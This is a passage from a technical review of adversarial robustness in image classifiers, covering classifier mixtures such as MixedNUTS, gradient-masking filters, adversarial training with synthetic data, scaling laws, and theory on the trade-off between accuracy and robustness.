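At α = 0.6, the robust model's margin of 0.933 on a correct prediction is well above the required 0.67, so the accurate model cannot overturn it. A mistake on a clean image with a margin of 0.378 contributes only 0.6 × 0.378 ≈ 0.23 to the wrong class's lead. If the robust model's second choice is the correct class and the accurate model prefers that class by its usual 0.982, the accurate model contributes 0.4 × 0.982 ≈ 0.39, and the mixture classifies the image correctly. At α = 0.75, the robust model contributes 0.28 to the wrong class and the accurate model contributes only 0.25 to the correct one,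 so the mixture repeats the mistake. Raising α therefore preserves more of the robust model's correct answers but also more of its mistakes.

The ordinary network, by contrast, is as confident in its wrong answers under attack as in its correct answers on clean images, so the worst case in the proof is close to what happens in practice.

The measured accuracies fit this account. As α passed 0.5, the mixture's accuracy under a PGD attack on the whole system rose quickly from near zero to more than 30%, about two-thirds of the robust network's accuracy under attack. Above 0.5, clean accuracy fell much more slowly as α increased. A developer can choose among these trade-offs by changing α, whereas TRADES needs a newly trained network for each value of β. Mixtures of two TRADES networks, one trained with β = 0 and the other with β = 6, also balanced clean and robust accuracy better than networks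 trained with β = 0.1 or 0.3. One mixture reached about 92.5% clean accuracy and 50% accuracy under 20-step PGD.

### A network that chooses the weight

The full version of adaptive smoothing chooses α separately for each image. In principle, this could remove the conflict, since a perfect choice would make the mixture correct whenever either model is. Bai and colleagues prove that such a choice exists by setting α to 0 if the accurate model is right and to 1 otherwise. But that rule needs the correct label, so it gives no practical way to choose α.

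The mixing network has to infer from the image how much weight to give each classifier. It is a modified ResNet-18 that takes internal features from both classifiers, and its task is similar to detecting attacks. The right weight also depends on which model the attacker targeted, because a perturbation designed for the robust model alone usually leaves the accurate model's prediction unchanged.

Carlini and Wagner's attacks on detectors had already defeated the design on which the mixing network is based. The network also gives the attacker another target, since lowering α shifts the output toward the vulnerable model's prediction. Bai and colleagues therefore trained the network on clean and attacked images, including attacks that tried to lower α. The method uses attacked images to train both the robust classifier and the mixing network.

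The mixing network's performance depends heavily on the attacks used to train it. The next table shows three versions of the network on CIFAR-100. For comparison, the robust classifier alone has 69.17% clean accuracy, 40.86% under PGD and 36.98% under AutoAttack.

| Attacks used to train the mixing network | Clean (%) | PGD without its gradients (%) | PGD with its gradients (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
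|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD without its gradients | 83.99 | 40.04 | 30.59 | 23.54 |
| PGD with its gradients | 83.96 | 39.80 | 34.48 | 26.37 |
| The PGD variants from AutoAttack | 80.90 | 39.26 | 38.92 | 32.94 |

Under AutoAttack, the first version loses more than thirteen points of robustness in exchange for almost fifteen points of clean accuracy. The loss appears to be less than one point when measured with the attack used in training. Training on stronger attacks recovers most of the lost robustness but lowers clean accuracy by three points. Adding a term to AutoAttack designed to lower α reduces the third version's accuracy only slightly further, to 32.80%.

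### Reshaping the robust model's confidence

*MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) removed the mixing network and returned to a fixed α. Mixing relies on the difference in confidence between the robust model's right and wrong answers, so *MixedNUTS* enlarged that difference.

They first simplified the accurate model's output by giving its predicted class a probability of 1 and every other class 0. When the two models disagree, the accurate model then wins if the robust model prefers its own answer by less than (1 − α)/α. They then transformed the robust model's class scores before converting them into probabilities:

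1. Standardise the scores to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
2. Add a constant c, which is negative in practice, and apply the GELU function, which brings low scores close to zero.
3. Raise the size of each score to a power p, keeping its sign.
4. Multiply the result by a constant s.

On CIFAR-100, the chosen values were c = −2.14, p = 3.57 and s = 0.612, with α = 0.986. The accurate model has only 1.4% of the weight, but this is often enough for it to decide the answer. If the robust model's two highest standardised scores are 7 and 4, with the rest near zero, its margin after the transformation is almost 1. If the two highest are 3 and 2.8, the margin is only about 0.001, well below the threshold of 0.014, so the accurate model can decide the answer.

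A simple search finds these values by trying 512 combinations of c, p and s. For each combination, it sets α so that 98.5% of the attacked images that the robust model classifies correctly keep a sufficient margin. It then picks the combination that leaves the fewest clean-image mistakes above the threshold. The search requires attacking the robust model once, on 1,000 images, which takes about an hour for CIFAR-100 and almost three hours for ImageNet on one graphics processor. Neither classifier needs further training.

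The transformation improved both clean and robust accuracy. On 1,000 CIFAR-100 images, clean accuracy rose from 77.6% with plain mixing to 82.8% with MixedNUTS, and robust accuracy rose from 39.9% to 41.6%.

MixedNUTS could easily have masked its gradients, because an output of exactly 1 or 0 doesn't change when the image changes slightly. Bai and colleagues therefore computed gradients from a differentiable stand-in that used the accurate model's original probabilities and mostly bypassed the transformation. When they let the gradients pass only through the transformation, robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 42.97%, and Square Attack found 12 adversarial images that the gradient attacks had missed. With the bypass, robust accuracy was 41.80%, and Square Attack found no images that the gradient attacks had missed.

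The 98.5% setting provides another check. The robust component resists attack on 42.66% of CIFAR-100 images, so under the guarantee the mixture should resist attack on at least 0.985 × 42.66%, or about 42.0%. The same calculation gives 70.0% for CIFAR-10 and 59.0% for ImageNet, where the setting was 99%. The measured values, in the same order, are slightly lower at 41.80%, 69.71% and 58.50%, probably because the search estimates margins from a sample and an approximate attack. The close agreement suggests that the mixture's robustness comes from its robust component. Still, the lowest robust accuracies that RobustBench lists for MixedNUTS come from its designers' own attacks.

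### How much robustness each point of accuracy costs

The next table compares each mixture with its robust component. The last column shows the robust accuracy lost divided by the clean accuracy gained. The CIFAR figures come from RobustBench and the ImageNet figures from Bai and colleagues.

| Mixture | Robust component, clean / robust (%) | Mixture, clean / robust (%) | Clean accuracy gained (points) | Robust accuracy lost (points) | Points lost per point gained |
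|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, adaptive smoothing | 93.25 / 70.69 | 95.23 / 68.06 | 1.98 | 2.63 | 1.33 |
| CIFAR-10, MixedNUTS | 93.27 / 71.07 | 95.19 / 69.71 | 1.92 | 1.36 | 0.71 |
| CIFAR-100, adaptive smoothing, 2020 component | 69.15 / 36.88 | 80.18 / 35.15 | 11.03 | 1.73 | 0.16 |
| CIFAR-100, adaptive smoothing, 2023 component | 75.22 / 42.66 | 85.21 / 38.72 | 9.99 | 3.94 | 0.39 |
| CIFAR-100, MixedNUTS | 75.22 / 42.66 | 83.08 / 41.80 | 7.86 | 0.86 | 0.11 |
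| ImageNet, MixedNUTS | 78.92 / 59.56 | 81.48 / 58.50 | 2.56 | 1.06 | 0.41 |

Mixing works best on CIFAR-100, where robust training had reduced clean accuracy the most. The ordinary network there is sixteen points more accurate than the 2023 robust component, compared with about five points on CIFAR-10 and seven on ImageNet. Mixtures recover between 49% and 62% of this difference on CIFAR-100, and a little over a third on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

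The last adaptive smoothing row and the CIFAR-100 row for MixedNUTS use the same two classifiers, so they can be compared directly. Adaptive smoothing has 2.13 points more clean accuracy but 3.08 points less robust accuracy. By that measure, the additional clean accuracy comes with a much larger loss of robust accuracy per point than the first eight points did.

Whether a mixture is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur. On CIFAR-100, MixedNUTS classifies more images correctly overall than its robust component as long as fewer than about 90% of the images are attacked. The break-even point is 71% on ImageNet and 59% on CIFAR-10. For adaptive smoothing, it is 43% on CIFAR-10. Most applications probably face attack rates far below these. But if one successful attack can do serious damage, overall accuracy is the wrong measure, and even a small loss of robustness may matter more than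 the gain in accuracy.

The mixture also needs more computation and memory. MixedNUTS uses 25% more operations per image than its robust component on CIFAR-10, 39% more on CIFAR-100 and about twice as many on ImageNet. Adaptive smoothing uses 51% more on CIFAR-100 because it also runs the mixing network. The number of stored parameters roughly doubles in every case.

A larger single network might use that computation better. Bai and colleagues tested this by training a TRADES network as large as their mixture, and it did no better than the smaller original. But they kept the original training settings, which probably did not suit the larger network, so the test is weak. The mixtures also benefit from more data, because the accurate component used on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 was pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger collection of photographs.

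On CIFAR-10, a single adversarially trained network, the 2026 vision transformer of Huang and colleagues, now has almost the same clean accuracy as the two mixtures and is more robust than either. It could also be the robust component of a new mixture, but the room for improvement is small. On CIFAR-100, their best network has much lower clean accuracy than both MixedNUTS and the better adaptive smoothing model, and lower robust accuracy too. RobustBench lists no mixture newer than MixedNUTS on either dataset.

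### Filtering small changes inside the network

*MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) also adds to a trained network, but it needs no second classifier. The method is based on the idea that an adversarially trained network still responds to small internal variations that help an attacker more than they help classification. A filter inserted before each activation function removes these variations.

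For each channel, which is one kind of feature that the network computes across the image, a single pass over the training set gives the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the values. The filter then changes each value a as follows:

- If a is within kσ of μ, replace it with μ.
- Otherwise, leave it unchanged.

The filter removes more variation when k is larger. With k = 0.25, one CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under a gradient attack rose from 73.87% to 74.74%, while its clean accuracy fell only from 93.27% to 93.24%. The filter adds little computation. Collecting its statistics took 102 seconds, and the attack ran only 2% slower with it.

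The filter's output is constant near μ, so its gradient there is zero. Amini and colleagues acknowledged that this masks gradients and tried two other attacks on a ResNet-18. Under Square Attack, which uses no gradients, adding the filter raised accuracy from 57.37% to 60.30%. But this attack is too weak to establish whether the filter improves robustness, because gradient attacks reduced the unfiltered network's accuracy to 49.12%.

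The adaptive attack penalised perturbations that changed the filtered values. It reduced the filtered network's accuracy only from 53.89% to 53.56%, which is still above the original network's 51.56%. The penalty steers the attack away from values that the filter would block, but it doesn't restore the missing gradients.

BPDA does restore them, by ignoring the filter when computing gradients. RobustBench reports the results for two CIFAR-10 networks:

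| Network | Original robust accuracy (%) | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack (%) | With MeanSparse, BPDA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 73.71 | 75.28 | 73.10 |
| RaWideResNet-70-16, 2023 | 71.07 | 72.08 | 68.94 |

In both cases, the filter appeared to improve robustness but actually reduces it, by 0.61 points for the first network and 2.13 for the second. SODEF also ended up less robust than its base classifier. The filter may remove some information that helped the network resist attacks, but the results do not show why robustness falls.

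Amini and colleagues also tested MeanSparse on a normally trained ResNet-18 with 94.36% clean accuracy. With k = 0.35, accuracy under attack rose from 49.09% to 56.36% at a budget of 1/255 and from 4.86% to 14.52% at 2/255. But it was only 0.03% at 4/255 and 0.01% at the usual 8/255, even though the attack did not correct for the filter's missing gradients. They concluded that MeanSparse is useful only on adversarially trained networks.

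## How data, compute and better losses moved adversarial training itself

Alternatives to adversarial training have had to compete with a method that kept improving. Better attacks later overturned DiffPure's original 2022 result on CIFAR-10, but even if it had held, it would have led for only about a year. In 2023, a larger, adversarially trained network reached 93.25% clean and 70.69% robust accuracy without purification. It still used the TRADES loss from 2019, and the gains came mainly from more and better training images and longer training.

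### Synthetic training images

Yang and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks resist attack on a much larger share of their training images than of new images. The obvious remedy is to train on more images. In 2020, a WideResNet-70-16 had 57.14% robust accuracy when trained on only the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, and 65.87% when also trained on photographs from 80 Million Tiny Images. That collection is no longer available because it contained offensive images.

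Two overlapping teams then tried synthetic images instead: Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, and Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*. Their method has three steps:

1. Train a diffusion model and an ordinary classifier on the original training images.
2. Generate a large set of new images and label them with the classifier.
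3. Adversarially train a network on a mixture of original and generated images.

One million generated images raised a WideResNet-28-10's robust accuracy by 6.29 points, to 60.73%. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) kept almost the same training procedure but used a newer diffusion model, which generates an image of a requested class (*Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*). The next table shows results for one architecture, WideResNet-70-16, across these changes. An epoch means 50,000 images processed, original or generated.

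| Extra training images | Epochs | Clean (%) | Robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 85.29 | 57.14 |
| Real photographs | – | 91.10 | 65.87 |
| 1 million, older diffusion model | 400 | 86.94 | 63.58 |
| 100 million, older diffusion model | 2,000 | 88.74 | 66.10 |
| 1 million, newer diffusion model | 400 | 91.98 | 65.54 |
| 50 million, newer diffusion model | 2,000 | 93.25 | 70.69 |

Between the first row and the last, clean accuracy rose by eight points and robust accuracy by more than thirteen. Better data raised both, whereas changing β in TRADES raises one and lowers the other. One million images from the newer model gave almost as much robust accuracy as 100 million from the older one with a fifth of the training, and clean accuracy was three points higher.

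The images don't have to be realistic to help. Gowal and colleagues fitted a simple Gaussian distribution to the training images of each class, and adding the blurry shapes they sampled from it raised robust accuracy by 0.93 points. Variety seems to matter as much as realism. Images from StyleGAN2, a non-diffusion generator, scored better than the older diffusion model's on the usual quality measure, but they stayed slightly closer to the original training images and gave lower robust accuracy (58.17% against 60.73%). The labels don't have to be very accurate either. With a labelling classifier that was right only 74.47% of the time, the WideResNet-28-10 still reached 58.15% robust accuracy.

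The generator's training data can matter more than any of this. On TinyImageNet, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, a WideResNet-28-10 reaches 51.56% clean and 21.56% robust accuracy without generated images. Wang, Pang and colleagues raised these to 53.62% and 23.40% with images from a generator trained on the same subset, and to 65.19% and 31.30% with images from one trained on all of ImageNet. Most of the second gain therefore came from ImageNet photographs outside the subset, which the classifier never saw directly.

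### More data or more training

Wang, Pang and colleagues also varied the number of synthetic images while keeping the number of training steps fixed. These are their results for a WideResNet-28-10 after 400 epochs:

| Synthetic images | Clean, best epoch (%) | Robust, best epoch (%) | Robust, last epoch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.55 | 54.37 | 45.29 |
| 100,000 | 88.20 | 58.85 | 53.42 |
| 500,000 | 90.76 | 62.76 | 62.77 |
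| 1 million | 91.13 | 63.35 | 63.50 |
| 50 million | 91.24 | 64.53 | 64.51 |

Without synthetic images, robust accuracy peaks at epoch 91 and then falls by nine points, a problem called robust overfitting. Adding 500,000 or more synthetic images prevents this fall. The extra data alone raised robust accuracy by about ten points at the same number of training steps, though generating the images also takes computation.

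Beyond 500,000 images, more data helps little unless the network also trains longer. With 20 million images, increasing training from 400 to 2,400 epochs raised robust accuracy from 63.69% to 67.31% and clean accuracy from 91.27% to 92.58%. In 2020, the same increase in training would have been useless because the network would have overfitted.

Extra data also made the choice of β less important. With one million synthetic images, raising β from 2 to 5 lowered clean accuracy from 92.46% to 91.12% and raised robust accuracy from 62.32% to 63.35%. Raising it further to 8 lowered both, to 90.25% and 63.19%.

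### A scaling law for adversarial training

Bartoldson and colleagues tried to predict how much adversarial training could improve with more data and computation. They trained eight WideResNets, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images. The images came in seven levels of quality, with Fréchet inception distances (FID) from 35.54 down to 1.65. FID compares the statistics of generated and real images, and a lower value is better. The study took more than 10²² arithmetic operations.

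They then fitted a formula for the TRADES loss on attacked test images:

L = 6.69 / N^0.24 + B / D^0.23 + E

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The other two values depend on image quality:

B = 9.89 · (1 + FID)^−0.28

E = 0.48 · (1 + FID)^0.16

E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited images. Poorer images raise E and lower B, so adding data cannot remove as large a share of the loss.

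The leading CIFAR-10 network has 366 million parameters and was trained on 500 million examples, drawn from 300 million different synthetic images and mixed with original ones. At an FID of 1.65, the formula gives it a loss of 0.70, with about 0.06 from the network-size term, 0.08 from the data term and 0.56 from E. Bartoldson and colleagues' conversion from loss to accuracy puts this at about 74% under 40-step PGD. The measured accuracy was 73.71% under AutoAttack, which usually gives an accuracy about one point lower than that PGD attack.

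E therefore makes up four-fifths of the predicted loss, and neither a larger network nor more images of the same quality can reduce it. Halving the other two terms would take a network about 18 times as large and 20 times as many images, or roughly 370 times the computation, for a gain of about five points. Even unlimited size and data would give only about 84% at this image quality. With perfect images, E falls to 0.48 and the limit rises to about 90%, the plateau that Bartoldson and colleagues report.

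They estimate that reaching human performance, also near 90%, would take about 10³⁰ operations even with unlimited CIFAR-10 data, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 graphics processors of the 2024 generation. The leading network needed a little over 10²¹ operations, so closing the remaining 16-point gap would take hundreds of millions of times as much computation.

The 90% figure is a long extrapolation, because no experiment came close to it or used perfect images. The team's second fitted formula gives an E of 0.52 for perfect images, or about 87% after the same conversion. Both formulas describe only WideResNets on CIFAR-10, and a better architecture or training method could change the limit.

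The formula was still useful at practical scales because it indicated that earlier networks were too large for the number of images they trained on. Bartoldson and colleagues therefore used the same amount of computation as the 2023 leader to train a network less than a third of its size on more data. The smaller network reached 93.11% clean and 71.59% robust accuracy, compared with the 2023 leader's 93.25% and 70.69%.

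The computation may grow more slowly in other settings. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reports experiments that trained text classifiers to detect spam until attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time. The computation needed grew roughly as N^0.60, where N is model size, so its share of the original training computation fell from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. The attack used in training mattered more than model size, since no model trained against a weaker attack met the target.

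### Attacked images that people also misread

Part of the predicted plateau may come from the test. Bartoldson and colleagues found that attacks on CIFAR-10 sometimes change what an image shows, although the ℓ∞ budget is supposed to be too small for that. Three members of the team and the AI model GPT-4 classified the 2,629 attacked test images that the leading network got wrong. (The network misclassifies 632 of these even without an attack.) The three people then classified the unmodified versions, and on average they were about 25% less accurate on the attacked ones.

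The team called an image invalid if fewer than two of the four raters gave the correct label and none gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid, which is 28% of the network's errors and 7% of the test set. For 39% of the invalid images, most raters chose the same wrong class as the network. Some attacks had apparently turned an image of something else into a recognisable bird, deer or dog.

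The study's better-known figure of roughly 10% is the average human error rate over all 10,000 attacked images, assuming that people would correctly classify the 7,371 that the network got right. Removing the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and estimated human accuracy from 90.46% to 96.46%. Invalid images therefore explain part of the robustness shortfall, but the network still failed on 1,902 images whose labels the raters could recover.

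The exact numbers are uncertain because only three people rated the images, all from the research team. Nobody checked the assumption about the other 7,371 images. The attacks also targeted the network rather than the raters, so 90.46% does not measure human robustness to attack. A different network would produce different attacked images and perhaps a different human score, so the close match between the human score and the predicted plateau is weak evidence that they have the same cause.

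Invalid images can also affect training. In one example, the ten-step training attack made a picture of a horse look like something between a horse and a dog, but the label remained "horse". A network trained on such images learns to ignore changes that people can see.

### New losses and architectures

Most recent work on the loss function tries to recover clean accuracy without adding data. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, found that adversarial training already keeps the class scores more stable on images where the defence fails than on images where it succeeds. They concluded that training for more stability would not help. Their method, RPAT, instead trains the model to change its scores steadily between the clean image and the attacked one. At the halfway point, the scores should be halfway between their values at the two ends. The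 penalty resembles LLR, but RPAT adds it to adversarial training.

Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, studied training images so close to the decision boundary that a tenth of the usual perturbation budget can change the prediction. Weakening the training attack on these images improved clean accuracy and hardly affected robust accuracy, whereas weakening it on the other images greatly reduced robustness. Their method, RAAT, therefore uses a weaker attack on the boundary images. It also blends two attacked versions of each image and trains the network so that its prediction on the blend matches the same blend of its predictions on the unattacked versions.

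In *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ding and Wang (2026) start with an ordinary pretrained network, find the 5% of weights with the largest gradients under attack and train only those. This reduces peak memory from 6.55 to 5.58 GiB, but each step takes just as long because the method still computes every gradient.

A larger improvement came from changing the architecture. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) kept TRADES and the 50 million images of Wang, Pang and colleagues but trained a vision transformer with a different optimiser. The next table gives CIFAR-10 results under AutoAttack. The second row shows RPAT added to ReBAT, an earlier method that averages the weights over training and lowers the learning rate more gently.

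| Change | Network | Before, clean / robust (%) | After, clean / robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPAT | ResNet-18 | 82.92 / 46.74 | 83.20 / 48.00 |
| RPAT added to ReBAT | WideResNet-34-10 | 85.25 / 54.78 | 86.76 / 54.97 |
| RAAT | ResNet-18 | 82.92 / 46.74 | 83.69 / 47.94 |
| RAAT | WideResNet-28-10 | 87.49 / 50.96 | 87.54 / 51.76 |
| Sparse fine-tuning | ViT-B | 85.04 / 41.16 | 82.55 / 41.61 |
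| Transformer, 50 million synthetic images | ViT-B/2 in place of WideResNet-70-16 | 93.25 / 70.69 | 94.35 / 71.31 |

RPAT and RAAT usually improve both clean and robust accuracy, but by about a percentage point or less. The gains depend on the starting method. Adding RPAT to TRADES slightly lowers robust accuracy on ResNet-18, and basic RAAT is slightly less robust than TRADES on WideResNet-28-10. Sparse fine-tuning loses 2.5 points of clean accuracy on ViT-B, and on two other transformers it loses robust accuracy as well.

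None of these experiments used synthetic images, so they don't show whether the first three methods would help the best networks. There is some reason to doubt that they would. Wang, Pang and colleagues tried an image-augmentation scheme designed for adversarial training, which had given the best robustness among such schemes when no extra data was used. With one million synthetic images, it gave 63.24% robust accuracy, no better than the 63.35% from ordinary cropping and flipping. The synthetic data had apparently already solved the problem that the scheme addressed. It could also make a new loss redundant if the loss helps by reducing overfitting.

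The transformer's advantage survives at scale. Wu and colleagues trained a larger transformer, ViT-L/2, for 10,000 epochs and reached 95.76% clean and 74.97% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, both higher than the leaderboard leader's figures. ViT-L/2 has fewer parameters than the leader and processed the same number of training examples, with a sixth as many different synthetic images. Bartoldson and colleagues' formula predicts about 73% robust accuracy for a WideResNet of that size, even if every repeated image counts as new. The transformer scored about two points higher, which suggests that the plateau depends partly on the architecture.

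On CIFAR-100, ViT-L/2 reached 82.45% clean and 44.07% robust accuracy. This single network is less than one point behind the MixedNUTS mixture in clean accuracy and more than two points ahead in robust accuracy.

These transformers depend heavily on synthetic data. When Wu and colleagues trained ViT-B/2 on the original CIFAR-10 images alone, it had 77.16% clean accuracy and 56.85% accuracy under 40-step PGD. Training on a mixture with nine synthetic images for every original one raised these figures to 94.40% and 73.77%.

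### Adversarial training on ImageNet

Synthetic images have helped much less on ImageNet, which already has more than a million training photographs. Gowal and colleagues used them to train a ResNet-152 and raised robust accuracy at 4/255 from 44.44% to 45.30%, with almost no change in clean accuracy. Larger networks, newer architectures and more real images have made a bigger difference. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* combined a very large network with a very large dataset to reach its 71.0% robust accuracy, so that result alone does not show how much each contributed.

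In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) compared 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Attack success fell by 3.2% on average with ten times as much data, and by 13.4% with a model ten times as large. They concluded that data quality, architecture and training objective matter more than scale. The models came from supervised, self-supervised and contrastive training, so these rates may not apply to adversarial training.

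Developers can also save computation on ImageNet by using a shorter attack. The robust classifiers in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) were trained with three PGD steps, compared with the usual ten on CIFAR-10. Three steps take little more than a third of the computation of ten, by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' count. Attack-free methods lose much of their claimed computational advantage when compared with this shorter attack.

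### Whether the alternatives had equal data and compute

Most comparisons between adversarial training and its alternatives use unequal data and computation. CURE and LLR, for example, predate the use of synthetic images. LLR's 52.81% robust accuracy is about 18 points below that of the 2023 adversarially trained network, but by 2020 adversarial training without extra data had reached only 57.14%. The difference between the methods is therefore probably closer to four points than eighteen, and some of those four may come from the 2020 network's larger size.

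Extra data might not help gradient penalties as much as it helps adversarial training, because in Yang and colleagues' comparison the penalised networks also failed on most of their training images. Training a network with a well-tuned penalty on 50 million synthetic images would settle the question.

Certified methods have used some of the same data. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) describes experiments with up to ten million of the synthetic images that Wang, Pang and colleagues used. LipNeXt's best CIFAR-10 results also relied on synthetic images. So a lack of data is not the only reason certified accuracy remains low.

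Purification and adversarial training can use the same diffusion model, but adversarial training uses it to generate images before training, while purification runs it on every image to be classified. Generating 50 million training images at about 20 steps each takes roughly a billion denoising steps. DiffPure, at 100 steps per image, reaches the same total after classifying ten million images. Adversarial training also needs computation for the attacks during training, but the finished network needs only one forward pass per image. Purification could still require less computation overall for a system that classifies few images.

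The best network size depends on the available data and computation, as the smaller network that beat the 2023 leader shows. Using the same architecture therefore does not make a comparison fair either. A method that needs less computation per step should get a larger network or more training, with its settings retuned.

A fair test would fix the total number of training operations, including those used to generate images and run attacks, and tune each method separately within that limit. Both methods would need access to the same images, including any used to train a generator or pretrained component, and would use the same amount of computation to classify each image. The test would also need adaptive attacks and repeated runs, because many of the claimed gains are small. When Wang, Pang and colleagues trained one network five times, its robust accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.12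 points.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' ImageNet comparison of two Swin-B networks comes fairly close to this standard. The network trained with a gradient penalty finished 4.54 points behind the adversarially trained one in robust accuracy, but with an equal compute budget it could have had about 1.6 times as much training. On CIFAR-10 with 20 million synthetic images, doubling adversarial training from 400 to 800 epochs added two points of robust accuracy. If extra training helped the gradient penalty by a similar amount on ImageNet, equal compute would narrow the gap but probably not close it.

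## Whether the data force a trade-off or the methods cause it

Better data and longer training raised clean and robust accuracy together, so earlier networks had not reached any limit set by the images. Such a limit could still exist at higher accuracy. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, listed four possible reasons why classifiers are vulnerable: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or nobody has found the right algorithm yet. Theorists have constructed tasks in which accuracy and robustness conflict, but nobody has shown that CIFAR-10 forces a large trade-off between them. The evidence on CIFAR-10 fits a shortage of training data better, and a 2024 calculation that put a low ceiling on CIFAR-10 robustness is almost certainly wrong.

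### A task with a provable trade-off

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, invented a task with two labels, −1 and +1. Each input has one reliable feature and d weak ones:

- The reliable feature equals the correct label y with probability p, and −y otherwise.
- Each weak feature follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

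The average of many weak features predicts the label well, even though each feature alone does barely better than chance. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the average has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change every feature by 2η, or 0.06, can shift that mean to −0.03y, and the sign is then wrong 99.9% of the time. The same attack is far too small to flip the reliable feature, which is always 1 or −1.

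Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most

p · δ / (1 − p)

Suppose the reliable feature is right on 95% of inputs and a classifier has 99% clean accuracy. The classifier is wrong on only 1% of inputs, so it must overrule the reliable feature on at least four-fifths of the 5% where that feature is wrong. If an attacker takes an input whose reliable feature is right and reverses its weak features, the result looks exactly like an ordinary input from the other class whose reliable feature is wrong. The classifier therefore overrules the reliable feature on at least four-fifths of these attacked inputs too, and gets them wrong. It classifies at most one-fifth of the 95% correctly, so its robust accuracy is at most 19%. Inputs whose reliable feature is already wrong can't raise this total, because the classifier could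 get them right under attack only by making more mistakes on clean inputs.

At 95% clean accuracy, the limit on robust accuracy is also 95%, which a classifier reaches by using only the reliable feature. Each further point of clean accuracy lowers the limit by 19 points, so at 96% it is 76%. More data would not help, because the theorem covers every possible classifier, including one designed with full knowledge of the distribution.

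Tsipras and colleagues found signs of the same pattern in real data when they trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten fives from sevens. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels weakly related to the label, while adversarial training ignored pixels whose relation to the label fell below a certain strength. Letting an ordinary classifier use more of the weakly related pixels raised its clean accuracy and lowered its robustness. On CIFAR-10, they also checked whether the loss of clean accuracy came from training only on attacked images. Training on half clean and half attacked images at 8/255 raised clean accuracy from 79.57% to 84.72% but lowered robust accuracy from 41.93% to 37.56%.

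The argument is still influential. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) extends it to quantum learning, using a model that mixes a component that stays accurate under attack with one that does not. Shifting weight between them can raise clean accuracy while lowering robust accuracy. The review *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) lists the trade-off among the fundamental limitations of robust training. But the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues applies only to data with this structure.

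Even if CIFAR-10 had this structure, the theorem would explain little of the remaining gap. The larger transformer that Wu and colleagues trained in 2025 has 95.76% clean accuracy and 74.97% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. If the AutoAttack figure is taken as the true robust accuracy, the theorem allows both results only when p is at least 94.6%. A classifier that used only the reliable feature would then have at least 94.6% accuracy with or without an attack. The theorem's model of the data can therefore explain a small loss of accuracy, but not the gap of about 21 points between the transformer's clean and robust accuracy.

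### Separated classes allow both

Yang and colleagues argued in 2020 that real images do not force a trade-off, because images of different classes are far apart. They call a distribution r-separated if any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart, and they proved that every such distribution has a classifier with 100% clean accuracy and 100% robust accuracy for perturbations up to r. The classifier is simple:

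g(x) = the class i with the smallest distance from x to any possible member of class i

For an unmodified input from class y, the distance to class y is zero and the distance to every other class is at least 2r. Moving the input by less than r changes each distance by less than r, so the distance to class y stays below r, the others stay above r, and the prediction does not change.

Yang and colleagues then measured ℓ∞ distances in four datasets, with colour values scaled to between 0 and 1. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet is a subset of the ImageNet classes. The middle columns give the smallest distance between two images with different labels. The last column gives half the smallest training distance divided by the usual budget. The theorem applies only if this value is at least 1.

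| Dataset | Usual budget ε | Two training images | Test and training image | Half the training distance ÷ ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 3.4 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 1.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 18 |

The SVHN figure leaves out three of 73,257 training images: two identical images with different labels and one that is mostly noise. Restricted ImageNet has a few similar cases.

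Yang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off comes from current training methods. They pointed out that the two classes in the task of Tsipras and colleagues overlap, because normal distributions extend without limit, so the classes are not separated. The theorem also requires a perturbation budget at least as large as the distance between the class means in each weak feature, whereas the usual budgets are much smaller than the distances between real images.

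### What existence does not prove

The separation theorem applies to every image that could occur, but the measurements cover only the images in the datasets. Yang and colleagues acknowledged this and argued that even if some possible images of different classes are very close, such pairs must be rare, because none appeared in the test sets.

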